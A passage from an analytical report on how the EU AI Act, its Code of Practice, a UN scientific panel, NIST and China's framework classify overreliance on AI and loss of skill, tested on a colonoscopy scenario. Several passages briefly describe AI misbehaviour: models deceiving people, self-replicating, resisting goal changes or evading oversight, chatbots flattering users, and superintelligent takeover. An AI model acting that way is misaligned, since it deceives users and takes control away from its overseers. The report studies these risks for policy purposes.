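- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

Overreliance would come under the second duty, which covers risks from the use of a model as well as from its development and sale. A provider therefore can't dismiss a harm merely because the model works as intended. The duty concerns risks across the whole EU, whereas Article 14, on automation bias, deals with one overseer and one system.

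Recital 110, which explains the lawmakers' intent, doesn't mention overreliance. Its examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, problems controlling autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a commentary by a company that hosts open AI models, also mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. These are only examples, so whether the harm qualifies depends on the definition.

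### The harm against each part of the definition

Under the definition reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The market impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The International AI Safety Report uses the term more broadly, for harm from widespread use of AI in general.

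The hardest requirement to meet is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Misplaced trust hardly meets it, since people can over-rely on a weak model too. Deskilling fits better, because an accountancy firm can stop training juniors only when a model can do their work, and at first perhaps only the most advanced models can.

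The most advanced models don't stay the most advanced, however. Suppose a leading model becomes able to prepare company accounts in 2027, cheaper models catch up a year later, and firms discover in 2035 that hardly anyone can check the accounts. By then many models have the capability, so the risk is no longer specific to the leading ones. The provider would have had to identify the risk in 2027, when there was little evidence of harm. This is less of a problem with a model that helps people build weapons, because it is dangerous as soon as it has the capability.

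The effect on the EU market is easier to show. A model's reach can be enough to cause it, but popularity alone doesn't qualify because there must also be some prospect of harm. The market would suffer if accountants couldn't work during an outage, or if firms had to accept any price rise because they could no longer do without the model.

Harm to society as a whole is only one of several ways to establish that impact. Enfeeblement would clearly count if it happened, but it is less clear whether it is "reasonably foreseeable". A provider could argue that it is not by quoting the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls society-wide effects of lost autonomy "highly speculative". The code gives some support to the opposite view, since its recitals invoke the precautionary principle where data are incomplete and tell providers to consider current adoption trends when identifying risks.

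The value chain runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compares these models to engines that power countless applications. If a model sounds confident when it is wrong, products built on it may well do the same, so misplaced trust can spread along the chain. Loss of skill depends more on each workplace, because one firm may keep its staff in practice while another using the same model does not. Still, the definition requires only that the impact can spread at scale, and a model that takes over the same task in thousands of firms probably meets that requirement.

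On this reading, the definition excludes an individual's misplaced trust but plausibly covers deskilling across a profession while the capability is new.

### The four risks every signatory must assess

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under *Article 55*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

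The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

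The description of loss of control could cover passive loss of control. If a tax authority had no staff left who could do a model's work, its managers might not dare to switch the model off, even though they could. A lawyer could argue that they had lost the ability to shut it down "reliably". But the code's examples of how loss of control might arise are all things a model might do, such as deceiving people, replicating itself or resisting changes to its goals. The wording allows for other causes, but a provider that tested only for those examples could probably defend its choice.

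The rules can also miss dependence on AI as a whole, because each provider assesses the risks that stem from its own model. If the tax authority could replace one company's model with a rival's, it would not depend on either provider, but it still could not work without AI. Every provider could truthfully report that its own model was replaceable, and no report would cover the authority's dependence on AI.

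Manipulation fits less well because, as with DeepMind's threshold, someone can become dependent on an honest assistant. Dependence could still matter here, since people who rarely check a chatbot's answers are easier to manipulate.

### Where the appendices come closest

The chapter does not mention overreliance, users' dependence on AI or loss of skill. It mentions human oversight mainly as something a model might evade, or as a feature of how people set the model up. One appendix lists "level of human oversight" as a source of risk and gives the model's degree of autonomy as its example. A model would score well on this measure if all its decisions went to a human reviewer, even one who approved everything.

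Another source of risk, "inappropriate use of the model", comes closest to overreliance. It includes using a model for tasks that don't match its capabilities. The list also includes poor reliability, a tendency to invent facts and the number of users. Together these describe most of what makes overreliance harmful, but the code treats them as causes of some other systemic risk. Only the number of users applies to dependence on a model that performs well.

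The code is more likely to cover emotional dependence, because it gives "public mental health" as an example of what providers should consider when they look for further risks, alongside critical sectors, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. A provider whose chatbot had millions of emotionally dependent users would struggle to justify not considering this risk at all.

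### How a provider would add a fifth risk

A provider must look beyond the four specified risks. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, incident reports, monitoring of its released models and anything the Commission's AI Office has told it. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

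The code lists six characteristics that help to make a risk systemic, though none is essential. The risk that accountants across Europe lose the ability to check accounts would fit four of them. It would grow with the model's capabilities and with its reach. It would be hard to reverse, because retraining a profession takes years, and it could cascade if banks and tax authorities relied on the unchecked accounts. It lacks the other two, because it would develop slowly and no small group could trigger it, but nothing in the code excludes a harm for being slow.

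Next, the provider would write scenarios, estimate the risk's probability and severity, and decide whether it was acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, such as a minimum share of accountants who must still find planted errors without help. The code also suggests surveys and other research into how models affect people, so a provider would not have to rely only on tests of the model.

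The usual timetable is less suitable, because at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations under the code, while a study of lost skill would need months or years. Monitoring after release could cover that longer period, and providers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. But by then firms would already be reorganising their work around the model.

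A more serious obstacle is that a provider has little reason to add the risk. Once it identifies a systemic risk, it must find that risk acceptable before releasing the model, or else reduce the risk or restrict the release. A provider that never lists deskilling avoids this work. The AI Office has some means of correcting this. Providers must take account of risk information it sends them and describe in their reports how they identified risks, so officials could ask why a provider had left out dependence.

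### What the earlier drafts listed

| Version | Risks that providers had to assess | Closest entry to overreliance or lost agency |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, late 2024 | Six: the later four, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | "Homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", under manipulation |
| Second draft | Five: automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight" | "Human agency" and reliance on a few models, among additional risks to consider |
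| Final version, July 2025 | Four: discrimination was no longer on the list | Public mental health, among examples to consider |

The first draft's manipulation category included an entry on knowledge, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. If millions of people get their explanations from the same few models, they may come to think about a subject in the same simplified way. This harm was an odd fit for the category because it requires no manipulator, and the second draft's description of manipulation no longer included it.

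The second draft came closest to covering the harm. It would have required signatories to consider any risk with large-scale negative effects on human agency, as well as "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on a few models. The final version's examples include neither phrase, though a provider can still raise both risks under "society as a whole".

### The argument over a short list

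The second draft's considerations for selecting risks included whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether model providers can meaningfully assess it, and whether somebody has already shown how to test for it. Cyberattacks meet all three. Deskilling is hard for providers to assess, because employers decide whether staff keep practising and a provider usually cannot observe what those staff can do unaided. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had similarly concluded that governments are often better placed to study effects on society.

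A short list also suits a regulator with few staff. In their statement on the final version, the chairs who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the duties to apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold. If providers had to report on every way AI might change society, they could fill their reports with vague paragraphs that nobody had time to check, and the assessment of weapons risks might suffer.

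Hugging Face made the opposite case against the first draft, arguing that the list almost entirely missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, unintentional damage from immature or inappropriate commercial use. It thought the drafters had relied too heavily on the risks that large developers already discussed in their safety policies. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it wants rules that smaller developers can follow, but the final four risks do resemble those in DeepMind's framework.

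The digital rights group CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a cause-and-effect link between advanced capabilities and the risk. As a result, discrimination and privacy had become optional, although recital 110 mentions both. On CDT's broader reading, overreliance would more easily meet the first part of the definition.

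Neither group was campaigning about lost skills, though. Hugging Face's alternative list covered failures in critical settings, information security and abuse at scale. Hugging Face also wanted risks grounded in evidence and dismissed loss of control as speculative. That objection would apply at least as strongly to enfeeblement. A longer list from these critics might have left out slow harms too.

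Of the reasons for excluding slow harms, the requirement for an established test is the weakest. Dependence stays off the list because it lacks established tests, and its absence gives providers less reason to develop them. DeepMind's missing severity ratings have the same effect. The second draft offered a possible compromise by accepting that providers might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to mitigate it. Providers hold detailed records of how people use their models, so the code could require them to measure signs of dependence and share the results with the AI Office. Employers and governments would decide how to respond, and providers would not be responsible for training Europe's accountants.

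### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, well ahead of the postponed rules on automation bias. According to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026), fines became possible on 2 August 2026, with the same limits as for breaches of Article 14.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out whether any provider has assessed users' dependence, because full reports go to the AI Office and signatories need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed how to forecast risks and how to identify harmful manipulation, a risk already on the list.

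Under the incident-reporting rules, signatories would not have to report a profession's gradual loss of skill until it led to a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a chatbot contributed to a user's severe mental health crisis, for example, a signatory would have to report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement.

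The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would come in mid-2027.

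## How the UN scientific panel, the US standards institute and China classify the harm

A United Nations scientific panel, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Chinese regulators have each published a broad, non-binding account of AI risks that includes dependence on AI. NIST treats this dependence as a fault in how a person and a system work together. The UN panel writes mostly about individual users, though it also describes countries that depend on AI they do not control. China's framework comes closest to describing a society that loses ability because its people rely on AI.

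### Companions and therapists in the UN panel's report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report, the panel's closest counterpart. The panel's job is to set out evidence and disagreements without prescribing policy. Its members broadly agree with the preliminary report of July 2026, but none has to endorse every point. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

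One of the preliminary report's seven domains is "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety". The chapter covers autonomy less than its title suggests. The panel does not define the word there or discuss lost skills, and much of the chapter is about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and languages that AI serves badly. The panel raises dependence when it discusses chatbots that people use as companions or therapists. In the short term, these can reduce loneliness about as much as human contact does.

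According to the panel, systems designed for engagement can reinforce negative emotions, encourage overreliance and make users easier to manipulate. The panel also describes sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which it traces to people's preference for answers that agree with them. The user's preference for agreement and the company's interest in long conversations therefore both favor chatbots that agree with users. If that is right, warning users that a chatbot may be wrong would not remove the main cause.

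At least 24% of American adults have used chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Neither figure measures dependence, because the 24% may include people who tried a chatbot and lost interest, and a harmful response can hurt a first-time user.

The harm to an individual can be as severe as death. Plaintiffs in several court cases allege that people died because chatbots responded badly to suicidal users. The panel does not estimate the number of such deaths, and the allegations do not establish that chatbots caused them.

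The panel is also concerned about a slower harm to small children, whose development could suffer if toys that hold conversations displace human contact. It does not estimate how often this happens. The harm differs from deskilling because toddlers have not yet acquired the skills in question, but it could be harder to repair than an adult's loss of practice.

### Lost skills in the panel's other chapters

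Someone who reads only the chapter on autonomy would miss most of what the panel has to say about competence, because the relevant passages are spread across the report:

| Subject of the passage | What is lost | Who loses it | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for useful AI | Critical thinking | Learners | A questionnaire study |
| Education | Mathematics that students only seemed to have learned | School students | A randomised experiment |
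| The economy | Skill at work | Workers | None, since the panel poses it as a question |
| The AI divide | Control over AI systems | Countries | Figures on who has computing power and expertise |
| Shared reality | The ability to tell true from false | Societies | Research on deepfakes and persuasion |

The experiment is the best evidence of the five. The researchers studied nearly a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics in Türkiye and published their results in 2025. In practice sessions, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with no AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints and worked through problems in steps did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring version reduced this effect.

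The experiment in Türkiye assigned students at random, so it avoids the main doubt about the Polish colonoscopy study, where a heavier workload might explain the results. But the students failed to learn something, while the Polish study tested whether doctors had lost a skill they already had. The panel reports how much the students gained during practice but not how far they later fell short, so its readers can't judge how serious the harm was. The experiment is more informative about remedies, because it suggests that changing the AI's design can prevent some of the damage without taking the AI away.

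It also shows why people may not notice the harm. A student whose practice scores have risen by half has good reason to think the lessons are working. The panel calls this an "illusion of competence".

The panel states that cognitive offloading can undermine critical thinking, but the evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. It cites a 2025 questionnaire study by Gerlich, which the International AI Safety Report also uses, but does not repeat that report's warning that such research is "nascent". Because both reports rely on the same study, they amount to one piece of evidence for the claim.

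The panel leaves open whether AI will raise productivity or "de-skill" jobs. It reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes this contrast to suggest that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. If so, institutions may also determine whether a profession keeps training beginners, and a society could prevent some deskilling without restricting AI.

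In its chapter on governance, the panel also argues that a country's capacity to govern AI depends partly on how AI affects skill and overreliance, as well as on what the country invests. This implies a loop in which officials rely on AI, become less able to judge it, and so supervise it less well, though the panel doesn't develop the idea. It says that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and that adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve outcomes. Both points count against the EU's oversight duty if companies can satisfy it by putting a person at the end of the process.

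### Countries that depend on AI they cannot inspect

The panel's most distinctive contribution is its warning that countries may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most other states depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt.

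An agriculture ministry might issue its drought warnings through a foreign company's model. If the company changes the model, raises the price or withdraws the service, farmers across the country are affected at once. The ministry's staff may know exactly how often the model is wrong and still have no alternative. This is a loss of human agency without overreliance. Often there is no deskilling either, because many countries in this position never had the expertise.

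The remedies therefore differ from those for an overtrusting user. The panel discusses local computing infrastructure, training, and models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer cannot revoke access to a model that a ministry already runs on its own machines, but it also cannot monitor how people use the model or stop them from misusing it. A country may have to accept a higher risk of misuse to reduce the risk of losing access.

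The panel also describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to distinguish truth from falsehood. This resembles deskilling on the scale of a society, and it would be hard to reverse if people no longer agreed on which sources could correct them. However, the panel attributes it to large amounts of fabricated and persuasive content, which could weaken this ability even if people never used a chatbot.

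### How confident the panel is

Unlike the UN's climate panel, the panel does not grade its confidence in its findings, so readers have to infer it from the wording. It lists the effects of AI on human flourishing and autonomy among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It calls the path from individual conversations to effects on society "poorly understood". Existing studies provide snapshots, such as documented harms and measures of engagement, but do not follow the cumulative effect over time.

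The UN scientific panel says the path to some outcomes, including epistemic erosion, is poorly understood. Yet its chapter on democracy says that epistemic erosion and two related effects corrode the shared reality on which civil society depends. The two passages may refer to different mechanisms, but someone who reads only the chapter on democracy will think the panel is more certain than it claims to be.

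The panel's warnings about catastrophe also do not clearly extend to dependence. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That wording could cover people who have forgotten how to manage without such a system, but the route to loss of control that Bengio describes there begins with a misaligned goal, as it does in the International AI Safety Report 2026.

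### NIST puts too much trust and too little in one entry

In July 2024, NIST issued *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a companion to its 2023 general framework. The profile helps organisations manage 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The seventh, "Human-AI Configuration", covers arrangements or interactions that can lead a person to treat a system as human, rely on it too much, show automation bias or become emotionally entangled with it.

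The same entry covers the opposite tendency, which NIST calls algorithmic aversion. If an assistant gives 100 answers and 90 are right, a reviewer who accepts them all lets through 10 mistakes, and one who rejects them all discards 90 right answers. Both reviewers are problems under NIST's entry, but the second would be a success under a rule aimed only at automation bias. NIST's entry therefore fits the definition of overreliance as a mismatch between trust and reliability better than most of the other frameworks do.

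It fits deskilling badly. The definition does not mention skill, and correcting people's trust would not restore it.

NIST says that risks can arise in a single model, in a particular use or across an "ecosystem", and that they can appear suddenly or over a long period. One of its ecosystem examples is an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders use the same model and so make the same mistakes at the same time. NIST does not say at which level the risks of Human-AI Configuration arise or how quickly they appear, but its definition refers to "a human and an AI system", which suggests one user at a time.

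In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could group the 12 risks under malfunction, misuse and societal risk, a scheme it takes partly from the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. NIST places Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)". The 2025 International AI Safety Report put passive loss of control under malfunctions, and the 2026 edition put reliance on AI under systemic risks. Within two years, closely related forms of the harm had appeared in all three classes of nearly the same scheme.

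Misuse is probably the worst fit of the three classes, since someone who believes a confident answer intends no harm and may be using the product as its maker advertised. NIST offers the grouping only as one possibility and says that some risks cut across the classes. But it lists data privacy under all three and Human-AI Configuration only under misuse.

NIST doesn't score the 12 risks by severity and leaves each organisation to assess their likelihood and consequences. It also restricts the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This excludes enfeeblement, so its absence doesn't show how severe NIST thinks it would be.

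NIST raises a further difficulty in connection with biased systems, which is that a harm presumes a baseline that the AI makes worse. Whether deskilling counts as a harm therefore depends on the baseline chosen. An accountant with an AI assistant may do better work than before on most days but worse work when the assistant fails, so an organisation that compares only the days when it works will record a benefit.

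### What NIST tells organisations to do

NIST links its suggested actions to the risks they address. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, reproduces one of them: when organisations sort AI systems into risk tiers, they should consider psychological effects such as emotional entanglement and algorithmic aversion. Other actions for Human-AI Configuration ask organisations to:

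- set acceptable-use policies for chatbots and decision-making tools, including which queries they should refuse;
- give users a way to report problems and seek recourse;
- involve users and operators in testing, including in crisis situations;
- keep tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the system;
- monitor how well people and systems work together over time;
- consider users' emotional entanglement before retiring a system.

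Separate tests of proficiency come closest to a safeguard against deskilling, because an employer that measures only the combined output of staff and software can't tell which of them is doing the work. But NIST does not ask employers to measure unaided skill before and after they introduce a system.

The action on retiring systems covers the harm people can suffer when a product they depend on disappears, even one that works well. It addresses their feelings but not whether they can still do the job without the product. NIST addresses that only indirectly, in its guidance on outside suppliers, where it tells organisations to test their fallback arrangements, which may include manual processing. Testing a manual process would show whether anyone still knows how to carry it out.

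The gaps exist because the public working group that helped shape the profile concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mostly address those subjects, which don't include the gradual loss of skill after release.

### The profile since 2025

NIST wrote the profile to carry out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, since its use was voluntary. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the parent framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes would be relevant to several of the profile's 12 risks, but they give no obvious reason to change the entry on Human-AI Configuration.

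According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned web guide, the revision was under way but had produced no draft by April 2026. The guide also says that some state laws, including one in Texas, refer to compliance with the framework in their safe-harbour provisions, which protect companies from liability. This can give the voluntary framework some legal force.

NIST has shifted its focus to other issues. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the priorities of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation as promoting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and security. The list does not include finding out whether people rely on AI appropriately, which becomes more important as adoption speeds up.

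### China's framework and the society that stops creating

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and the wider effects of its use. It classes dependence and loss of ability as wider effects, alongside disruption to employment.

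One entry covers addiction to human-like interaction, in which users become emotionally dependent on a product that behaves like a person, and this dependence affects how they act. The harm begins with individuals, as in the UN panel's chapter on companions, but the framework classifies it as a social and ethical risk.

Another entry warns that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create independently, which would damage education and innovation. Here, harm to individuals adds up to harm to the country. A student who leaves an essay to a chatbot loses some practice, which may matter little to that student. If most students do the same, the country may have fewer people who can produce new ideas, which would also affect people who never used a chatbot.

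The framework gives no time scale for these entries and cites no studies for them. The experiment in Türkiye supports the concern about learning. Much less evidence suggests that weaker learning leads to weaker national innovation, and AI might increase a country's output of new ideas even as fewer of its people could produce them alone. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether one values the ideas themselves or people's ability to produce them.

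Loss of control has its own entry, separate from weakened ability. It covers active loss of control, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. However, a population that had stopped learning to work without AI would presumably find it harder to switch off a dangerous system.

The framework grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Including scale is useful because more users can raise the grade, whereas the EU AI Act does not classify a tool as high-risk just because millions of people over-rely on it. But the framework grades applications one at a time. If a thousand small study aids each had a modest number of users, every one could receive a low grade while students' abilities declined across the country.

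In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like AI services, open for comment until 25 January 2026, that address the same emotional dependence. Under the draft, providers may not design services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or inducing dependence. They must be able to recognise signs of dependence and intervene, and must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

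The two-hour limit is far easier to check than the EU's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. It is also crude, since a dependent user might talk to a chatbot for ten minutes at a time, thirty times a day. The duty to recognise dependence could identify that user, but it requires the company to monitor people's emotions closely. The draft covers only services that simulate a personality and engage users emotionally, so a plain homework assistant could weaken a student's learning without falling under it.

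### Which framework describes a harm to a population

A harm is collective, not just individual, if it would remain after each user's own problem was solved. By this test, NIST's Human-AI Configuration entry covers only individual harm, because nothing in it would be left to manage if every reviewer trusted every system to the right degree.

The UN panel's account of dependent countries does meet that criterion, because a ministry's well-informed staff still could not inspect or replace a foreign model. But that harm comes from concentrated computing power and expertise, and the panel does not claim to know how individual users' overreliance would come to harm society. China's entry on learning and creativity has the least evidence behind it, but it is the only entry in the three documents that connects individual reliance to social harm. It treats reliance on AI as the cause of weaker education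 and innovation in a country.

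## One scenario placed in each framework: from one clinician to a whole health system

Colonoscopy is a good test case for comparing the frameworks because researchers have measured how well doctors perform it before, during and after the use of AI. In this scenario, a country's hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The scenario assumes that the software runs on a general-purpose AI model, because narrow tools like those in the Polish and Norwegian studies would fall outside DeepMind's taxonomy, NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

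### One doctor, one hospital, one country

In the smallest version of the scenario, which takes a few seconds, a doctor notices a slightly raised patch of bowel but moves on because the software hasn't marked it. The patch is a precancerous adenoma. This is automation bias because the doctor saw evidence that the software was wrong and still deferred to it. The error may harm one patient, but the doctor hasn't lost any skill.

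In the hospital version, doctors have used the software for so long that they find less when it is off. In the Polish study, detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of patients. For every 1,000 patients examined:

- before: 1,000 × 0.284 = 284 patients with a finding;
- after: 1,000 × 0.224 = 224 patients with a finding;
- difference: 284 − 224 = 60 patients.

The study's confidence interval for the difference is 16 to 105. An adenoma may never become cancer, and a later examination may find it, so the difference of 60 does not mean 60 missed cancers. The loss applies only when the software is off. If a hospital examines 10,000 patients a year, 2% of them without the software, it will find adenomas in 12 fewer patients.

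The same calculation gives a different result for Norway. Pedersen and colleagues report that the 13 doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before AI and 30.0% after its removal, or three more per 1,000. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell for three and rose for three. The figure of 60 therefore holds only if deskilling caused the Polish fall and other hospitals would see the same effect.

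In the nationwide version, medical schools have taught colonoscopy only with the software for a generation. Then either the software stops working everywhere, or it starts missing one type of growth and nobody can tell.

This outcome requires assumptions beyond multiplying the hospital's loss. Suppose the country carries out a million examinations a year (an invented figure) and every doctor performs like the Polish ones. With the software off, doctors find growths in 224 patients per 1,000 instead of 284, a serious loss that leaves 60,000 fewer patients a year with a finding. If nobody can do the examination, the loss is all 284 per 1,000, or 284,000 patients a year.

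### What the country version has to assume

The same loss has to happen everywhere at once. It is fairly easy to imagine the software failing this way, since the product in the Norwegian trial works with most endoscopy systems and one fault or withdrawn licence could affect many hospitals. But it is harder to imagine doctors all losing their skills at the same time, because hospitals adopt software at different times and some let their doctors practise without it.

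The country must also have no reserve of skilled people, such as retired doctors, recruits from abroad or doctors at clinics that never bought the software. A reserve would normally take decades to disappear, and only if new doctors failed to learn the skill. The little evidence about beginners suggests that they still learn it when they train with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally, and concluded that AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain much of the result. The Norwegian trial doesn't settle whether beginners learn the skill, since even its "inexperienced" doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies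 before it began.

Finally, retraining has to be slow. Pedersen and colleagues treated 100 colonoscopies as the minimum for a technically adequate examination and called doctors experienced after 1,000. Suppose the country has ten doctors left who can teach, and each can supervise 1,000 examinations a year. If trainees can work and teach after 100 examinations, within two years the country has 1,210 doctors who can work unaided. If they need 1,000, the number doubles each year and takes seven years to reach 1,280. With no teachers left, the number stays at zero until one arrives from abroad. The speed of recovery therefore depends heavily on the reserve of teachers, and even a few make a large difference.

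An error in the software would go unnoticed across the country only if there were no independent check. When every examination uses the software, a falling detection rate could mean worse software or healthier patients. Comparing results with a few clinics that work without it could show which.

### Where each framework puts the three versions

A dash in the table means that no category fits without stretching the framework's wording.

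| Framework | One doctor | One hospital | One country | Duty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind taxonomy | Misinformation | Overreliance | Socioeconomic harm, on the 2024 wording | None | None |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Overreliance | Overreliance or loss of human agency | Loss of human agency | None | Experts' ratings of each category |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Reliability, or automation bias under autonomy | Weaker skills, under autonomy | Passive loss of control, in a footnote | None | None |
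| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Automation bias | — | — | Provider enables awareness; hospital assigns competent overseers | "High" legal tier |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | — | — | Systemic risk, if the provider identifies it | Assess and reduce the risk | Provider's own estimate |
| UN scientific panel | — | Open question about "de-skilling" | Dependence on AI the country cannot inspect | None | None |
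| NIST profile | Human-AI Configuration | — | — | Voluntary actions | Left to each organisation |
| China's framework | — | Weaker ability through reliance | Weaker ability through reliance | None binding | A grade for each application |

The EU's high-risk rules do not cover the hospital's weaker performance when the software is off, because there is then no output to over-rely on. They do not cover the country-level case either, because each duty applies to one provider or one hospital. The rules for general-purpose models leave out the smaller cases, since a single missed growth, and probably a single hospital's loss, would be too small to count as systemic.

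The UN panel's account of overreliance is mostly about companion chatbots, so it has no category for a professional who accepts a wrong answer. Its entry in the last column also fits only partly, because the panel's concern is foreign control. That concern would not cover a country that owned its software but had no doctors who worked without it.

NIST's entry concerns misplaced trust in AI, which doesn't describe the Polish doctors working without it, so the hospital cell is empty. NIST's "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations share one model's mistakes, comes close to the country version, but it would apply equally to a country full of skilled doctors. China's entries on dependence describe lost ability, so they don't cover a doctor who accepts one wrong reading but has lost no skill. That case would presumably belong among the risks that arise when people apply AI.

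Four rows show no duty because their authors are researchers or advisers with no power to impose one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* splits even the single wrong reading between two categories, classifying the software's error as a malfunction and the doctor's acceptance of it as a systemic risk. The report also says that current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. This does not make the country version of the scenario less of a concern, because the software there only needs to read images.

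### How little the severity ratings change

Only the EU's legal tier and the MIT experts' ratings include a public measure of severity, and neither distinguishes between the three versions of the scenario. EU law classifies the medical software as high-risk before any doctor uses it, and that classification stays the same whatever happens to doctors' skills across the country.

The experts rated broad categories, but anyone can apply their scale to the example. Suppose, as another invented figure, that 5% of patients with missed growths die as a result. One doctor's mistake may cause one death. A hospital that examines 10,000 patients in a year without the software misses growths in 600 more patients than before, and 30 of them die. Both fall in the "substantial" level, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. The national toll of 14,200 deaths a year is "severe".

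A country that has lost the whole skill scores only one level above a doctor who makes one fatal error. Deaths would pass one million, the threshold for "catastrophic", only after about 70 years without retraining anyone. Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. Losing colonoscopy alone would cause far fewer than a million deaths in that time, so an expert who expects loss of agency to be catastrophic must be thinking of many professions, many countries or a different kind of harm.

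### Decisive and accumulative risk

Many losses of this kind might together create an existential risk. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

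Decisive risk starts with one superintelligence that disrupts nearly every part of society and quickly becomes impossible to correct. Accumulative risk comes from many ordinary AI systems that each affect some parts of society, with effects that reinforce one another over time.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and lost rights have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust their institutions, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Loss of skill is not one of the five threats, but it would fit easily, since hospitals in a blackout need staff who can work without software.

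On this scheme, the country whose software stops working is an accumulative case, because each hospital's choice was harmless, resilience declined for decades, and the outage is the trigger. It isn't clearly existential, since the country could recruit teachers from abroad, so Kasirzadeh's weaker reading, accumulative catastrophic risk, fits better. The version in which the software makes errors that no one notices fits the accumulative category less well, because patients die without any triggering event. If every hospital depends on one supplier, the disruption has a single source, although that source is not a superintelligence.

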